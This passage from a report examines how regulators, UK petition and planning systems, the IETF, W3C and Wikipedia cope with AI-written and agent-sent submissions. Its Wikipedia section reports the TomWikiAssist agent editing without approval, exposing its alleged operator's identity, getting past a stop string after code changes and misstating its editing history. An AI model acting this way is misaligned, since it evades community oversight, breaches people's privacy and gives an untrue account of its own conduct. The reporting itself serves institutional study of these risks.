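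Spangher and colleagues warn that an AI tool for summarizing comments could have the same bias toward procedure, and its summaries would then mostly repeat what the agency's lawyers already know. They tested models on writing comments, not summarizing them, so an agency would still have to check for this bias. A summary can also omit wording that the agency might have adopted. In their data, an AI classifier judged that agencies had adopted language directly from 26% of the comments matched to newly added provisions, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of such judgments.

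An agency can test its AI sorting software by having staff read a random sample of the comments the software sets aside. Suppose the software marks 7,000 comments "no new argument", and staff read 200 of them and find four that raise a significant point. That is 2%, so the 7,000 probably include around 140 such comments, and the agency should improve the sorting and search them again before it finalizes the rule. Staff should also check comments from unions, companies and individuals separately, because software that works well overall may still miss most of the significant points from one group.

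## Petitions, standards bodies and Wikipedia

A regulator weighs reasons, so it can use a sound argument from almost any sender. Petition officials, by contrast, count people, standards groups seek agreement among their participants, and Wikipedia's editors change a shared text. An agent can do a different kind of harm in each case, so no single rule suits all these institutions.

### Petitions

To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's website, a person gives a name, an email address and, if they live in the UK, a postcode. Each signer needs a different email address. The site emails the signer a link, and the signature counts only after somebody clicks it, according to the BBC's *Why bots probably aren't gaming the 'Cancel Brexit' petition*. The government responds to petitions on the site that get 10,000 signatures.

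As with rulemaking comments, clicking a link in a confirmation email doesn't prove that the named person exists. In 2019 a petitioner complained that the UK Parliament's petitions site had accepted the name of Basil Brush, a puppet fox from children's television, with Buckingham Palace's postcode. Staff replied that they also use automated and manual checks to block bots and disposable email addresses, and that they watch for suspicious signing patterns. They keep the details of these checks secret. In another reply, staff said the system tries to make signing easy while discouraging dishonesty, much as paper petitions did.

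An agent with a mailbox could complete every step that a signer sees. If one eligible person tells an agent to sign for them, the count still matches the number of supporters. If the agent signs from 200 mailboxes, it adds 199 people who don't exist. Officials should therefore limit each eligible person to one signature, and they have little reason to ask who or what filled in the form. AI-text detectors can't help because a signature contains no prose.

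False signatures matter most near a threshold. A thousand of them would take a petition from 9,500 signatures to 10,500 and get it a government response, but they would have made up 0.03% of the three million signatures on the 2019 petition to cancel Brexit when the BBC examined it.

The documented abuse predates today's agents. Mark Avery's blog quotes a staff reply about suspicious signatures that officials removed from an earlier petition about the EU referendum. The three security experts the BBC consulted in 2019 agreed that the email check was a deterrent. In the UK Parliament petition *Replace petition email verification with postcard to prevent bogus signatures*, the petitioner disagreed, claiming that anyone with moderate coding skills could build a system for false signatures in a few days. A postcard would be harder for an agent to intercept than an email, but it would cost money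 and delay every honest signer. These sources don't show how well the checks work against agents in 2026.

### Planning objections in Britain

British residents can object to a planning application, and the council has to consider the relevant points. Objector, a service launched at the end of 2025, helps them object. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the software analyzes an application and ranks the possible objections by their likely impact, and the resident can then buy a set of letters, reports, speeches and a video for £45. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* mentions a rival that charges £99 for a letter.

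A resident who buys a letter, reads it and sends it has made an AI-assisted submission. A real person with a real grievance is behind it, so a council has no good reason to disregard it. Hannah George, co-founder of Objector, argues that the service "levels the playing field" for people who can't afford a planning consultant. RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, accepts much of this, noting that applicants have long had professional help that residents lacked.

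But letters sent with a genuine mandate take just as long to read. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about one housing application. They included an error-filled 160-page report criticizing a 35-page transport statement. Peters, writing in a magazine for local government, reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. At five minutes each, one planner would need about 132 hours to read them, or more than three working weeks.

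Councils could reduce this load without judging who wrote each objection. They could ask each resident for one objection per application, with a one-page summary, and let a later version replace an earlier one. The Midlands resident could still have made every argument, but the council would have had one document to answer instead of 500 emails.

Councils can also put pressure on the companies. Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* asks platforms to produce short, structured letters with a footer disclosing AI use, and to prompt users to remove anything they don't understand. Under the guidelines, platforms must not invent case law or local policies. Councils can reach a few companies much more easily than thousands of residents, but the guidelines don't affect people who use a general chatbot.

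Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* describes a property company's chief executive who pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from invented neighbours. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay just over £100. A footer disclosing the use of AI would have made no difference, because the council needed to check whether the neighbours existed.

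The British government is looking at using AI to handle the submissions it receives. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a trial by the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, where staff can spend weeks sorting the responses to a draft local plan. The tool could help staff handle large numbers of responses, but as with federal dockets, they would have to check what it sets aside.

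### How a proposal becomes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposal that has no official standing and expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Some new ideas then go to a session called DISPATCH, where participants decide whether a problem belongs at the IETF. According to the IETF, they may send a promising idea to an existing working group, to an exploratory meeting or back to a mailing list.

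If a working group adopts the draft, its members revise it, mostly by email. The chairs then judge whether there is "rough consensus" by asking whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, not by counting votes. After further review, the draft can become an RFC, the IETF's permanent form of publication.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web. Many proposals start in its Community Groups, which people can join with a free account and no membership, according to W3C's *Call for Participation in AI-Driven Web Standards Specification Community Group* (2025). The working groups that write W3C's formal standards consist mainly of representatives of member organizations and invited experts. An unknown agent could therefore reach W3C's early discussions much more easily than its later ones.

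### Duties that assume a person

IETF participants who know that they, their employer or their sponsor own a patent covering a contribution must disclose the patent or stay out of the discussion. This rule protects companies that build products to an IETF standard from unexpected demands for payment.

An agent fits this rule badly because it has no employer and owns no patents. Suppose a company's agent has no information about the company's patents and proposes a compression method that the company has patented to a working group, without the company's lawyers knowing. Perhaps nobody has knowingly concealed the patent, but other companies could spend years building products around the method before learning that they need a licence. The IETF can avoid this problem by treating the operator as the contributor and requiring them to read each proposal before the agent sends it.

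Copyright raises a similar problem. An IETF participant pointed out that someone who prompts an AI model can't know whether the output infringes. John Levine called this "an excellent point" and noted that the IETF had so far avoided trouble over borrowed text.

An RFC's listed authors carry long-term responsibility for it and must approve the final text. *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that AI tools never be credited as authors and that the human authors answer for everything the tools generated. The proposal is one person's draft, not adopted policy, and it covers only the final documents.

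Carpenter has found disclosure harder to settle. In early June his draft required authors to disclose when AI had created a substantial part of a document. Martin Thomson objected, in a message that Eliot (2026) quotes, that people use such notices to avoid responsibility for their text. By June 20 Carpenter had softened "must" to "expected" and marked the whole clause as an open issue. Thomson's worry is reasonable, but under Carpenter's draft authors are already responsible whether or not they disclose, so a notice only tells readers what to check.

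### AI-written drafts and emails

In February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general mailing list that some of his working groups were receiving "AI slop emails". Moriarty (2026) replied that student assignments written by AI usually take longer to read if the student hasn't read them first, and expected the same of IETF work. Another participant described AI-written drafts that received AI-written reviews, with the drafts and reviews apparently coming from different people. These reports come from annoyed readers and don't show whether agents sent the messages unattended.

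A working group can suffer from this even though it doesn't count votes. Its members reach agreement by asking what others mean, conceding some points and noticing who has changed their mind. In *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), Farrell observes that people who rely on AI tools don't seem to ask such questions. A reader who doubts that the sender holds the stated view has nobody to persuade, so Farrell thinks the rational response is to ignore the message like spam.

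Feng, the other author, writes with AI because English is not his first language. He reads the original messages and decides what he thinks, then asks an assistant to draft a reply and corrects every draft until it says what he meant before sending it. This is a good model for AI-assisted submissions, and it lets capable engineers take part who might otherwise stay silent. The two disagree about whether it would be better if AI-written messages had no telltale signs, but they agree that the IETF should write guidelines.

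Participants have suggested several rules:

- One wants to ban AI so that it is always clear who is accountable.
- Another would have authors declare whether they used AI and whether they personally verified the result.
- A third, quoted by Farrell and Feng, would publish guidance for people to give their agents, such as putting the main point first and checking claims before posting.

The declaration is worth having even if some people lie in it, because an author who falsely claims to have verified a draft gives the chairs a clear reason to stop discussing it. A critic of disclosure expects people who submit the worst drafts to lie, perhaps because their employer pays a bonus for a published RFC. The same people could lie to get around a ban, which would also exclude Feng.

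The IETF had adopted none of these by late summer. Its steering group issued no new statements between its March and July meetings, according to the IETF chair's report. In August, Farrell and Feng still found no shared norms for AI in discussions.

The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) makes each person responsible for their output, whether or not they use AI. The board sees a use for AI in writing tests and finding gaps in a standard, but warns of "second-hand burdening", in which people generate long arguments for others to read. W3C has not endorsed the note. In an April exchange on a W3C mailing list, reproduced by Karp (2026), one participant argued that blaming AI tools is just a polite way of asking particular people to make less noise.

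There is little sign so far of a flood in the numbers. The IETF's annual summaries for 2023 and 2025 allow a rough comparison.

| IETF activity | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wrote drafts | 2,832 | 3,112 | +10% |
| People who posted to mailing lists | 3,177 | 4,457 | +40% |
| Messages to mailing lists | 138,303 | 143,903 | +4% |
| RFCs published | 173 | 208 | +20% |

Many more people posted, but each sent fewer messages on average, whereas a few agents posting heavily would have raised that average. The summaries also give totals for drafts, but the IETF seems to have counted them differently in the two years. All these figures cover the period before Hilliard's complaint.

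The best evidence for 2026 comes from *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026), which covers 1,473 drafts from January to April. Jiménez combined statistics on word choice with ratings from several AI models and found a limited amount of machine-like style and no clear growth, though four months is a short time to see any. Jiménez thinks AI use is becoming more common but that people probably edit the results before submitting them.

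The scores can't identify individual AI-written drafts. The median score was 56% in a group working on collaboration between agents and 12% in one working on a compact data format. Jiménez attributes the ranking to subject matter, since abstract prose scores higher than descriptions of byte layouts. Non-native English also raises the score, so a chair who rejected high-scoring drafts would turn away people like Feng.

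A standards group should therefore require that every message come from a person who holds the view it expresses and can change their mind. An agent can still test a specification or find a broken example, and its operator can report the result, which others can check without relying on anyone's opinion.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia has admitted automated editors for most of its history, but their operators have to ask first. On the English-language site, the long-standing procedure works roughly like this:

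1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot and states on its user page who runs it.
2. The operator files a public request describing the task, the pages it affects, the planned speed and the amount of human supervision. They may also have to show that other editors want the task done.
3. Editors ask questions. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small group of experienced volunteers, may then allow a trial, often of a few dozen edits.
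4. The bot makes its trial edits, and anyone can inspect them.
5. The group approves the bot, refuses it or asks for another trial. Approval covers only the task described, so a substantially different task needs a new request.
6. The operator answers complaints and remains responsible for the edits. An administrator can block the bot if it malfunctions or goes beyond its approval.

The operator is normally identified by a Wikipedia account name, which may be a pseudonym. Other editors can still see the account's history, question its owner and refuse the owner's next request. This gives Wikipedia much of the accountability that matplotlib lacked, without collecting legal names.

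Wikipedia has a stronger reason than most software projects to require permission in advance. Unlike a pull request, an edit to most Wikipedia articles takes effect at once, so readers see any mistake until somebody corrects it.

### The agents that didn't ask

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how, in the first week of March 2026, an account of that name began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. It also added to its user page, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy" of its contributions, a promise that only its operator could usefully make.

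One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and another blocked the account. Blocked users can usually still edit their own discussion page, so days later an editor asked there what the agent had been for. Its long answer included its alleged operator's full name, though Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' identities. An editor posted the stop string again, but it no longer worked. That editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code since the first attempt. The agent wrote a conduct complaint against the editor, and administrators then blocked it from the discussion page too.

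The agent then wrote on a blog that it had been told to edit Wikipedia but had picked the articles itself, and that no human had approved the changes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. It called the block "fair" because it had not filed for approval. It also claimed to have been making accurate edits for weeks, which conflicts with the dates in The Wikipedian. This is a well-documented uninvited submission, although some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent.

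The second case is less certain, because nobody has shown that the account involved was an agent. On March 19 editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to many articles, ignoring warnings and hiding its location behind home internet connections. It went quiet and administrators blocked it.

Editors disagreed about whether the old rules covered these cases. Some argued that a ban on "bot-like editing" applies to agents whatever technology they use. Others replied that editors had learned to recognize bots by speed and volume, while an agent can work at a human pace. One editor pointed out that Wikipedia would treat an agent and a person impersonating one the same way. That is right when deciding whether to block an account, since neither account had permission to edit as it did.

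The rules on text have since become stricter. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the earlier guideline prohibited only new articles that AI wrote from scratch. People may now use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content. An agent that writes articles therefore seems unlikely to get approval.

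### Where prior permission could work

The bot procedure suits narrow, repetitive tasks. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, which would mean 600 mistakes in its next 10,000 edits. A bot that only repairs broken links will tend to make similar mistakes, so volunteers can find and undo them together. An agent that chooses its own subjects may make a different mistake each time, and 50 good edits about forecasting are weak evidence of how it will handle a living person's biography.

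A trial's results also apply only while the approved software stays the same. TomWikiAssist's operator changed the agent's code within days, and model developers release upgrades every few months. An institution that approves agents should limit each one to a defined task, require a new trial when its model changes, and let the approval expire.

Vetting an agent before accepting its work is worthwhile only if the agent submits to the same institution often. If volunteers spend 20 minutes reading a bot's request and two minutes checking each of 50 trial edits, approval takes two hours. That is less than a second per edit if the bot then makes 10,000 useful edits. But if an operator wants to send one bug fix to each of 300 software projects, and every project runs the same procedure, volunteers spend 600 hours on approval. Reviewing the fixes directly, at half an hour each, would take 150 hours.

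Large projects with recurring chores can therefore copy Wikipedia's approval process for bots, as LLVM in effect did for its build-file bot. A small project would do better to simply require that a person review and send each change. A code host could run one approval process for agents that submit to many projects, though each project would still need the right to refuse them. Standards bodies could approve agents that check the formatting and examples in drafts, but not agents that argue for a position. An approval process would not work for petitions, because testing an agent cannot make it a supporter.

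Requiring permission also doesn't stop operators who never ask for it. Volunteers caught TomWikiAssist by reading new articles, which they would have had to do even if every honest operator had filed a request. But the requirement let administrators block the account quickly, without first proving that its edits were bad, because its operator had never asked for permission.
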